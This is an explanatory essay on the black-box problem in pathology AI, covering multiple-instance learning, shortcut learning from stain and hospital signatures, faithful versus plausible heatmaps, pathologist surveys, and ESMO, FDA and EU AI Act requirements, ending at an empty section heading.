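# Right Answers for the Right Reasons: The Black-Box Problem in Pathology AI

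## How a pathology model reaches an answer, and what counts as a right reason

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue. A pathologist examines a thin, stained slice under a microscope, or a digital scan of it, and reports whether it contains cancer and, if so, what type and how aggressive it is. Computational pathology uses software for part of this work. Models trained on scanned slides detect tumours, assign grades, estimate survival and predict genetic mutations that no pathologist can see. Some are already products, including Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, which have regulatory approval for cancer detection, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review for the computational pathology group of MICCAI, an international society for medical image computing.

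Most of these models are black boxes. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, use that term for models with so many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in the millions, that a person cannot follow how they combine into a prediction. Often the developers cannot follow this any better than the users can. A correct answer from such a model may be based on the disease itself or on something that merely accompanied it in the training slides, and the answer alone does not show which.

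### From tissue to score

A pathology image starts with laboratory work, much of it manual, which Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*. Formaldehyde halts decay in the specimen. Technicians then embed the tissue in paraffin wax, cut slices 2 to 5 micrometres thick and mount them on glass. Because the slices are almost transparent, the laboratory stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Every step can leave traces in the image, such as burnt edges from the surgeon's cautery, ink on a margin, a fold or an air bubble. Stain colour also differs between laboratories and drifts within a single one. A pathologist who finds a slide unreadable can usually ask for another, but an algorithm has to work with the image it is given.

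A scanner then produces the whole-slide image. For a large specimen, this can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, too many for a typical network to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a typical procedure: scanning at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, screening for artefacts, halving the resolution, and cutting non-overlapping tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, each covering 256 by 256 micrometres of tissue. At these settings, a scan of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels filled with tissue would yield about 9,500 tiles.

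Each tile next goes through a foundation model, a large network already trained on many slides. It turns the tile into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The small model in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) takes a tile of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 colour values, and returns 384 numbers. The eight models in the benchmark *PRISM* (2026) return between 512 and 2,560. Many pathology foundation models learn by self-supervision, from the images alone without diagnoses, and nobody specifies what any number in the embedding should stand for.

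What remains is to get from thousands of embeddings to one answer. The hospital's records usually supply one label for the whole slide, "cancer" or "no cancer", and no label for any tile. Multiple-instance learning is training under that condition. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, state the assumption behind it: a slide is positive if at least one of its tiles is positive, though which tile stays unknown. Their method, still in wide use, gives each tile a share $a_k$ and averages the embeddings by those shares:

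$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\}}, \qquad \mathbf{z}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\mathbf{h}_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of tiles and $\mathbf{h}_k$ is the embedding of tile $k$. The matrix $\mathbf{V}$ recombines the embedding into a new list of numbers (64, 128 or 256 in the original experiments, with little difference between them), and tanh squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ combines the entries into one raw score per tile. The exponentials and the division, together called a softmax, convert the raw scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. For example, three tiles with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 get attention weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%.

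The average $\mathbf{z}$ is the slide embedding. Its length doesn't depend on the number of tiles, and their order doesn't affect it. A small final classifier turns $\mathbf{z}$ into a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of cancer. Training adjusts $\mathbf{V}$, $\mathbf{w}$ and the classifier together until the scores fit the slide labels as well as possible. Because this fit is the only criterion, training will exploit any feature that predicts the label, whether it is nuclear shape or a tint in the stain.

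### Where the opacity lies

Anyone who has the model file can print every quantity in this chain, but the numbers have no medical meaning. By contrast, Innani and colleagues describe a simple regression that predicts tumour grade from nuclear area, the count of dividing cells and the density of glands. Each coefficient in that regression applies to something a pathologist can measure, whereas the 212th number in a tile embedding doesn't correspond to anything in particular.

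A single coordinate of an embedding need not mean anything by itself. Suppose we replace every embedding $\mathbf{h}_k$ with $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}_k$, where $\mathbf{R}$ is any invertible matrix, replace $\mathbf{V}$ with $\mathbf{V}\mathbf{R}^{-1}$, and have the final classifier undo $\mathbf{R}$ first. The numbers in the embeddings change, but the attention weights and the final score stay the same. The embedding may well hold information about dividing cells, but as a pattern across many coordinates that nothing in the pipeline labels. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) write in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* that people can take in pictures, plots and text directly, but not abstract spaces with more than three dimensions.

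The attention weight comes closest to an exception, because it belongs to a place on the slide. Ilse and colleagues presented it as a way to interpret the decision, since the diseased tiles should ideally receive the high weights. But a weight gives only a tile's location and its share of the total attention. It does not show whether the nuclei, the colour or a fold in the tile mattered, or even whether the tile pushed the score up or down. Researchers also dispute whether attention explains a prediction at all.

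Publishing a foundation model's weights and documenting its training data does not make it any easier to see how the model reaches an answer either.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

The usual reply to doubts about a model is to test it on slides it has not seen. Developers report accuracy (the proportion of right answers) and very often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

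An invented example shows what both figures can miss. Hospital A sends 500 slides, 80% of them cancerous, perhaps because it is a referral centre. Hospital B sends 500, 20% of them cancerous. Their laboratories stain slides slightly differently. One model responds only to the stain, and labels every slide from A as cancerous and every slide from B as cancer-free. Another responds to the tissue, and correctly labels 80% of cancerous slides and 80% of cancer-free slides wherever they come from. At a third hospital, half the slides are cancerous.

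| Slides tested | Stain-only model: accuracy | Stain-only model: AUROC | Tissue model: accuracy | Tissue model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 |
| A alone | 80% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.80 |
| B alone | 80% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Third hospital | 50% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.80 |

Each model finds 400 of the 500 cancers in the pooled slides and raises 100 false alarms. Testing them on slides held back from training would not distinguish them, because those slides come from the same two hospitals. At the third hospital, the stain-only model labels every slide cancerous if the staining resembles hospital A's and every slide cancer-free if it resembles hospital B's. It is right half the time in either case.

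The stain here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but does not reliably predict it in the patients the tool will be used on. The hospital is a confounder, a variable linked to both the label and the look of the image. Splitting the test results by hospital (stratified evaluation) exposes the problem in the AUROC but not in the accuracy, which stays at 80% within each hospital. The developer also has to know which variable to split by. Plass and colleagues list candidates whose effects a person would not notice, including the patient's age, the date of preparation and the scanner. Hospitals leave measurable signatures in real slide collections.

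### Two tests for a right reason

For an answer to rest on a right reason, the output must depend on the evidence, so that changing the evidence in the image changes the score. The link between that evidence and the disease must also hold in the patients on whom the tool is used.

The stain-only model passes the test of driving the output, since only the stain changes its score. It fails the test of being linked to the disease, because that link must hold among the patients the tool has to distinguish. It would fail even if only hospitals A and B ever used the tool and their patients never changed. A doctor at hospital A uses the tool on hospital A's patients, whose slides all carry the same stain, so the stain provides no basis for distinguishing them.

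Under either test, evidence can count as a right reason without being a cause of the disease. Dead tissue inside a brain tumour did not cause the tumour, but pathologists rightly use it as a sign of aggressive growth. A model can also use right reasons and still be wrong, or use wrong ones and be right. The tissue model above and the stain-only model are both right about four slides in five.

### Explanations that are faithful, plausible, both or neither

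Because the score does not reveal what drove it, developers add explanations. The most common is a heatmap, which colours parts of the slide by the importance that some method assigns them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. These properties are easy to confuse, but an explanation can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, and it also applies to pathology models.

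Suppose a model assigns a high grade to a prostate cancer, and the heatmap highlights cribriform glands, a sieve-like growth pattern that pathologists associate with aggressive disease. If blanking out the glands lowers the score, the explanation is faithful as well as plausible. Even then, researchers still need to check that the glands are linked to outcome in the patients at hand.

Suppose instead that the heatmap highlights a pen mark at the edge of the slide, and the model really does use the pen mark. That explanation is faithful but implausible. The explanation method has succeeded in exposing a bad model, even though the heatmap looks like a failure of the method.

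An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a heatmap can highlight the cribriform glands when the stain is driving the score, and a pathologist who sees the familiar pattern will trust the answer more. Jacovi and Goldberg, who suggest this may be the worst case, give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending prediction and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

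An explanation that is neither faithful nor plausible, such as a heatmap that highlights empty glass when the model is responding to the glands, will mislead fewer people than one that is plausible but unfaithful. It can still lead a laboratory to discard a sound model.

An expert's approval of a heatmap is therefore evidence only of its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words whenever it is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

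Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model and so misrepresents it somewhere, which is why the same paper calls for methods that are faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Six years later, how to measure faithfulness is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes researchers relying on indirect measures that make different assumptions and whose results can vary between models and tasks.

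### When the feature is new to pathologists

An implausible explanation might mean that the model used a shortcut, as with the pen mark, or that it detected something real that pathologists had not described. One example, from colorectal cancer, has several years of follow-up.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn and colleagues trained a model to predict survival from H&E slides without specifying which features it should use. They report that the high-risk slides shared small groups of tumour cells close to fat, which they named the tumour adipose feature. Two years later, Plass and colleagues used it as their example of a feature that still lacked scientific validation, because nobody had yet confirmed in independent patients that it tracks survival.

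Pathologists had meanwhile found nearly the same feature through the microscope. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024) reports that, in the same year as Wulczyn's work, another group described places where at least five tumour cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) finds the two features strikingly similar and notes that pathologists can learn to score the machine-derived one. A meta-analysis published by July 2026, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, links contact between tumour and fat to worse outcomes in colorectal cancer.

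The link to the disease therefore has decent support, but all the studies in the meta-analysis are retrospective, and Wulczyn and colleagues name differences in treatment as a confounder they could not fully control. The evidence that the feature drives the model's output is weaker. The 2021 paper reports that the feature is highly associated with the model's risk predictions, but an association does not establish that removing the fat would change the score. The feature may also be less uniform than its name suggests. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023), which found a related pattern of inflamed fat, cautions that a machine-derived group of tiles may mix several structures, so that no precise definition fits them all.

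Even so, in 2021 a pathologist who accepted only familiar features would have rejected this one, and would probably have been wrong. Unfamiliarity is a reason to run both tests, but it doesn't determine the result of either.

### The vocabulary of the 2026 review

Researchers have used terms such as "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" almost interchangeably. Innani and colleagues distinguish seven terms by the question each one addresses and by what it describes.

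| Term | Question | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a pathologist follow the reasoning from the model itself, with nothing added? | The model |
| Explainability | Does faithful, suitable evidence accompany the output? | The added evidence, such as a heatmap |
| Transparency | Is there enough information to scrutinise, reproduce and monitor the system? | The system's documentation |
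| Causal validity | Does the highlighted feature influence the prediction? | The tie between explanation and output |
| Causability | Does the explanation help a pathologist to a useful causal understanding? | The explanation, as an expert judges it |
| Justifiability | Can the hospital reasonably defend using the tool? | The governance of its use |
| Contestability | Can pathologists and patients challenge or override the output? | The clinical workflow |

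The distinction between causal validity and causability matters most for right reasons. Causal validity concerns only the model, and testing it means covering the highlighted region or altering the feature to see whether the prediction changes. "Causal" here refers to the model's computation, not to what causes the disease. Causability concerns the expert's understanding of the explanation. The review's example is a survival model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, whose prediction depends on a pattern of dead tissue ringed by crowded tumour cells. Pathologists already know that pattern is a bad sign, so the explanation has both properties. If the same model depended on the edge of the slide, a heatmap highlighting the edge would have causal validity but no causability.

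Causal validity is close to faithfulness, but it concerns only one feature and is tied to one kind of test. The review lists "fidelity" as a separate criterion, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because its example of a fidelity test is also its test for causal validity, which is to remove the highlighted regions and check whether the prediction degrades.

Causability is related to plausibility but is a stricter standard. Holzinger and colleagues, who coined the word, defined it as the extent to which an explanation gives an expert causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a given setting. An explanation that looks sensible but gives the expert no new understanding is plausible but low in causability. However, the measures that the 2026 review proposes are mostly agreement with experts and with established grading criteria, which comes close to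 measuring plausibility. The tumour adipose feature would have scored poorly on such measures in 2021 and would score much better today, without any change in the model. Low causability can therefore result from a gap in medical knowledge as easily as from a fault in the software.

Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires a feature to both move the prediction and make sense to a pathologist. A feature can meet both conditions and still not be a right reason, because its link to the disease may be weaker in another hospital's patients. The closest check in the review is cross-site robustness, which is whether explanations stay consistent across institutions, scanners and stains. This consistency is not enough, because a heatmap can mark the same structure everywhere even when that structure's link to the disease differs between sites. Few studies test even for consistency. Most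 validate on held-out slides from the institution that supplied the training data, where a model that relies on a shortcut can still perform well.

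## Why hospitals and regulators ask for explanations

People want explainable AI in pathology for different reasons, though they often treat explanation as a single thing that a tool either has or lacks. A pathologist about to sign a report wants to know whether the tool's result is right for that case. A lawyer looking into a missed cancer wants to know whose mistake it was. Developers want to find faults before release, and researchers hope the model detects something about the disease that pathologists have missed.

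### What each use requires

Plass and colleagues argue that explanations should help the pathologist decide whether to rely on the software, especially when the two disagree. Such an explanation has to cover a single case, be quick to read, and be something the pathologist can check against the tissue. Their example is software that calculates the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain for Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells. If the software shows which nuclei it counted as positive and which as negative, the pathologist can recount a small area and correct any mistakes. The network that found the nuclei can stay a black box because the pathologist can check its output.

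The same approach can work for a judgement with several criteria. *The key to an effective AI-powered digital pathology* (Jarrahi, Davoudi and Haeri, 2022) describes a system for grading meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour. The system presents the findings that would justify a higher grade, such as dividing cells or invasion of the brain. The pathologist confirms or rejects each finding and then decides on the grade.

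This kind of check works only if the pathologist can see the evidence. When a model predicts a mutation from an H&E slide, a heatmap can highlight a region, but nobody can tell by looking at that region whether the gene is mutated. The laboratory has to sequence the tumour, and the pathologist then no longer needs an explanation to know whether the prediction was right.

Assigning responsibility for an error requires a record more than a visual explanation. The record has to show which version of the model ran, on which scan, what it displayed and what the pathologist did next. Innani and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who overrides a suggested grade and notes the disagreement in the report, which triggers a review. An explanation generated months later, perhaps by an updated model, could not show what the pathologist had seen. If the dispute is about a software defect, the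 explanation also has to be faithful, because a plausible but unfaithful one could shift blame to the wrong party.

Nobody has settled who that party should be. *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (King, Wright and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which almost half of pathologists thought the vendor should bear some of the liability. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* (King, Williams and colleagues, 2022), which draws on a separate set of interviews, quotes a pathologist who compared accepting AI output unchecked to signing out a trainee's case without reviewing it, which the pathologist would never do.

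Developers looking for faults need explanations across many slides. These explanations must accurately show what the model relied on, even when the result looks absurd, such as a heatmap highlighting a pen mark. In *From What to Why, the Growing Need for a Focus Shift*, Border and Sarder (2022) argue that tracing decisions back to features of the input lets developers identify bias quickly. According to Plass and colleagues, quality-assurance staff in a hospital laboratory also need to know the tool's limits and whether it will work on that laboratory's own slides.

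An explanation used for discovery must describe a feature precisely enough for other researchers to find it in other patients, as happened with the tumour cells lying close to fat. *Beyond XAI*, which concerns molecular cancer biomarkers, proposes that studies report separately whether the pattern in the explanation, the biological association and the clinical value replicate. One can replicate without the others, for example when a second team's model produces the same heatmap because it learned the same shortcut as the first team's.

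### Is opacity keeping these tools out of hospitals?

Jarrahi and colleagues call the black box "one of the largest stumbling blocks" to AI in pathology, but they have no survey data to support this. In *A Boveri perspective on cancer biomarker testing using artificial intelligence*, Conde, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) say that a lack of trust has slowed the adoption of AI that predicts genomic alterations. They hypothesise that better explanations, tied to standardised descriptions of tissue, could help.

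Much of this literature is theory, as the 2023 review by King and colleagues shows. They selected 101 documents for relevance rather than rigour because they wanted to collect people's ideas about what makes adoption succeed. They identified trust as essential for everything beyond simple counting tasks, and explainable AI as one proposed way to earn it.

King and colleagues put those ideas to 25 pathologists (20 consultants and 5 trainees) in interviews at five National Health Service organisations in northern England. Most, however, did not see the black box as a problem if a proper evaluation had shown the tool to be accurate and useful. Several said that pathologists are black boxes too, since experienced ones may struggle to say how they reached a diagnosis and colleagues in other departments rarely question their reports. Some worried that requiring explainability would limit what AI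 could do. All five organisations belonged to a national programme that develops pathology AI, so the interviewees may have been friendlier to it than most pathologists.

In *Pathologists’ first opinions on barriers and facilitators of computational pathology adoption*, Swillens, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2023) found much more demand for explanation. They surveyed 38 people in the Netherlands and 32 elsewhere, most of them pathologists. Of the 70 respondents, 37 required a full functional explanation of the algorithm, including 32% of the Dutch group and 78% of the international group. Prospective validation, which tests the algorithm on new patients as they come in, was wanted by 50 respondents.

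Yet 61 of the 70 said they would start using such tools now to support cancer diagnosis if they were available. So at least 28 people both required a full explanation and were willing to start. They may have assumed that the product would come with an explanation, or the requirement may be less strict than it sounds. In the 16 interviews that accompanied the survey, 6 people named the black box as a barrier and 7 named liability.

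Both samples are small, and larger voluntary surveys have other problems. The international survey *Physician perspectives on integration of artificial intelligence into diagnostic pathology* has no response rate because of how it was distributed, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

Observing how people use a tool would give better evidence than asking how they expect to use it. The closest available evidence comes from EMPAIA, a German-led project that let pathology laboratories try AI products from several vendors. *Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance* (Zerbe, Schwen and colleagues, 2024) reports, from what it calls anecdotal feedback, that users did not trust results that failed to match criteria pathologists can assess, such as glandular units. Users also complained about slow analysis, awkward correction of errors and poor integration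 with laboratory systems, none of which an explanation would fix.

A comparison with radiology also suggests that opacity is not the main obstacle. As of December 2024, radiology accounted for 76% of the AI-based medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and pathology for under 0.5%, according to *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*. Many radiology products use the same kinds of deep network, so opacity alone can hardly explain the gap. Radiology images are digital from the start, while many pathology departments still work from glass slides.

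### Can proven reliability replace an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medicine already relies on treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium in bipolar disorder is still uncertain. London says that evidence of benefit justified those treatments, and that theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. He argues that developers can gather equivalent evidence for an algorithm by testing it on the task it will perform. He adds that insisting on interpretable models may mean accepting less accurate ones, which would be worse for patients. He concludes that regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate and reliable.

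Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes formal validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that transparency can provide the same justification, because anyone who trusts an explanation must then justify trusting the method that produced it. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it, because a reliable prediction does not determine what is best for the patient.

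Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that doctors cannot use existing explanation methods to judge whether to trust a decision about one patient, though they don't claim that explanations are unnecessary in principle. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may cover the diseased part of the lung, but the same area holds other structures, and the map doesn't show which of them influenced the model's output. The doctor has to guess, and is likely to assume that the model relied on the same features a doctor would. They therefore put rigorous validation first, and reserve explanations for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour over many cases.

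Rudin (2019) agrees that such explanations are poor but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, she argues that an explanation added to a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would make the model redundant. She wants developers to build models that people can follow directly. She also denies that this makes models less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or number of previous convictions.

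This part of Rudin's argument is harder to apply to slides, because they are images rather than sets of meaningful variables. Border and Sarder recommend creating such variables by having one network outline cells, glands or other structures, measuring their size, shape and texture, and basing the prediction on those measurements. This is feasible when pathologists already know what to measure. It helps less when nobody has described the useful signal, and much of the interest in predicting mutations and survival is in such signals. Innani and colleagues note that pathology still has few strong examples of models that first predict named features and then use them to predict the diagnosis.

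London's third premise is the hardest to defend in pathology. A randomised drug trial assigns treatment by chance, so if the treated patients do better, the hospitals they attended are unlikely to be the reason. A validation study on archived slides has no such randomisation, so shortcuts a model learned from the training slides can also work on the test slides. Testing on slides from a new hospital exposes reliance on the old hospital's stain, but not on a correlation that holds in most hospitals, such as the one between a mutation and the tumour type that usually carries it. Research on biomarker models has found models that rely on correlations of this sort.

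A defender of the reliability argument can answer that this calls for better validation, such as testing the model within each tumour type. But someone first has to suspect that tumour type matters, and a method that shows what the model responds to can suggest which groups to test separately. Explanations are therefore useful even on London's terms. Reliability would still determine whether the tool is fit for use, and the explanation would help decide how to test reliability fairly.

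Reliability is sometimes enough by itself. ArteraAI's prostate test uses biopsy images and clinical data to identify patients who will benefit from short-term hormone treatment. Its developers validated it on a randomized trial of that treatment, and the treatment significantly reduced distant metastasis only in patients the test had marked as positive. Randomization makes the comparison between treated and untreated patients in that group fair, whatever information the model used. The result might still not hold in a laboratory whose slides look different. EAGLE, a model that predicts EGFR gene mutations from lung cancer slides, is safe because in its first clinical use it spared patients only a rapid preliminary test, and every patient still had full sequencing.

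### What the ESMO panel made essential

Both examples appear in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, a consensus from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published online in November 2025. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues report four rounds of anonymous voting by 37 experts, including pathologists, oncologists, computer scientists, ethicists and a patient advocate. Consensus required at least 75% agreement.

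The panel required three things for clinical use: a sound reference standard to compare the tool with (ground truth), good performance against that standard, and performance that holds up across populations, scanners and laboratory protocols (generalisability). The other evidence the panel asks for depends on what the tool does.

| ESMO class | What the tool does | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
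| A | Measures an established biomarker from the material a human expert would use, such as HER2 staining | Agreement with at least two experts, blinded to the AI and to each other |
| B | Predicts an established biomarker from other data, such as a mutation from an H&E slide | Comparison with the standard test; retrospective clinical validation as well if the tool is to replace that test |
| C1 | Predicts a patient's outcome regardless of treatment | Retrospective study on high-quality routine or trial data, with comparison to markers already in use |
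| C2 | Predicts who will benefit from a treatment | Comparison between treatment groups, and a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

The panel asks for stronger evidence when a result is harder for a pathologist to check. A class A result is easy to verify by eye, so a study of agreement is enough. Nobody can tell from a slide whether a class C2 prediction is right, so the panel wants evidence from treated patients. Even when a class B tool performs as well as the standard assay, 28.6% of the panel would recommend a confirmatory test before treatment.

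The panel says explainability "may not be mandatory". Under that heading, it recommends checks for whether a model relies on shortcuts, which are more useful to developers than to pathologists using the model. One is to remove the relevant tissue and see whether performance falls more than it does when the background changes. Another is to add blur, stain changes or text to the image and see whether the model's output changes. The panel also suggests confirming that highlighted regions are anatomically plausible, though that alone tests only plausibility.

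The framework's weak point is that these checks are optional. A model could satisfy all three essential requirements by relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the disease in every validation cohort, and the developer may skip the checks that might reveal this. The panel asks hospitals to monitor tools after adoption and investigate when performance drops, but that would catch a shortcut only once it had begun to fail, possibly after it had affected some patients.

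### Scaling the evidence with the risk

Innani and colleagues accept that hospitals don't always need an explanation, but they think explanations contribute strongly to trust in the early years of a technology, in high-stakes decisions and in regulatory review. Since neither the FDA nor the European rules specify how much evidence about explanations is enough, developers don't know what to provide and reviewers don't know what to ask for.

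Their proposal has three levels. For low-risk uses, such as pre-screening slides, a heatmap that people inspect by eye may be enough. Moderate-risk uses should require numerical importance scores and measurements of how faithful those scores are. High-risk uses should require several explanation methods and tests of whether the explanations hold up at different sites.

The principle is sensible, but the example for the lowest level is questionable. Pre-screening is low-risk only if someone still examines the slides that the software passes as negative. The ESMO panel warns that false negatives from pre-screening can have serious consequences, and wants the standard test to confirm negative results unless the tool has proved at least as good. The risk therefore depends on what happens after the output as well as on the task. A heatmap inspected by eye is also weak evidence at any level because,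 as the review acknowledges, it cannot distinguish spurious correlations from causal reasoning.

The top level would be hard to meet now, because the more faithful methods can take hours per slide and pathology has no shared benchmark for explanations.

### What the law requires now

American regulators ask mainly for information about the device. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of nonbinding guiding principles. They call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", so a manufacturer that cannot explain how its model works can still follow them.

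One provision of US law comes closer to requiring explanations. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a device if clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a slide-reading tool is still a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

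When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021, it weighed whether pathologists did better with the software. The software marks the spot on a slide most likely to contain cancer, so the pathologist can look there and judge. According to the FDA's announcement, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without, first unaided and then with the software. Assistance improved cancer detection on individual slides by 7.3% on average and did not affect the reading of benign slides. The study did not examine final diagnoses, which usually draw on several biopsies. In the announcement, the FDA does not mention any test of which features the model used.

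Ibex Prostate Detect, which the FDA cleared in 2025, produces a heatmap of probable cancer as its output. Its maker reported how often the highlighted tissue was cancerous, which tests the heatmap's accuracy but doesn't establish what in the tissue led the model to highlight it.

FDA authorisation does not guarantee that a device has been proven reliable either. Aldea and colleagues note that clinical validation data were missing for more than 40% of FDA-approved AI devices in 2024. If a hospital followed London's argument and used one of those devices without an explanation, it would also lack the evidence that is supposed to make an explanation unnecessary.

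In Europe, software that analyses slides for diagnosis falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). Manufacturers must demonstrate scientific validity (a link between the test result and the medical condition), analytical performance and clinical performance. Plass and colleagues argue that a black box cannot meet the first requirement, because showing the link requires understanding why the tool works. That reading seems too strict, because a study can establish a statistical link between a score and a disease without explaining how the model works. Plass and colleagues also ask for validation in independent groups of patients when they discuss the tumour-and-fat feature. Their argument does hold for software that claims to measure something specific. For example, the manufacturer of a Ki-67 tool has to show that its number comes from counting stained nuclei.

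Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the deployer, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't require a particular method or a reason for each result. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the Act if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they generally do for cancer diagnostics.

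This duty does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which originally had to comply by August 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. If lawmakers adopt that change, Article 13 in its present form may never bind slide-reading software.

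Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public services. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient whose cancer diagnosis relied on a slide-reading model has no claim under Article 86 unless the model also falls under Annex III.

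European data-protection law helps such a patient only a little. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so it usually doesn't cover a diagnosis that a pathologist has reviewed. Aldea and colleagues argue that patients should at least know when AI has meaningfully affected their care. They cite the German Medical Association's ethics committee, which wants explicit consent when AI replaces a doctor's judgement, unless a clinician has checked that the result is plausible.

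## Answers that come from the hospital, the stain or the patient's background

In the invented example of hospitals A and B, a model could predict cancer from the stain because the two laboratories stained differently and one hospital had more cancer. Hospitals in real slide collections usually differ in both ways. A hospital's staining, scanning and tissue handling leave traces in its images, which are called its site signature. Its patients differ too, partly because the surrounding area influences their age and ancestry. If they have more aggressive tumours, the hospital's slides also look different for medical reasons, so the signature can include some real biology.

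### Early cases from X-rays and skin photographs

An early demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018), which used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, against about 1% at the other two. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule based only on the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, would have scored 0.861 on the held-out NIH and Mount Sinai images. The network could have learned this rule, since a similar network identified the hospital more than 99.9% of the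 time. The drop on the Indiana images doesn't by itself prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital, because those images may also have been harder for other reasons.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a commercial melanoma detector on pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The detector identified 84% of the benign moles as benign without ink and 46% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Each mole was its own comparison, so little besides the ink could explain the change.

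The Zech problem was more extreme in COVID-19 models, because developers in a hurry often took their positive and negative X-rays from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The models' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but between about 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps highlighted text markers at the edges of the X-rays.

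### The site signature in The Cancer Genome Atlas

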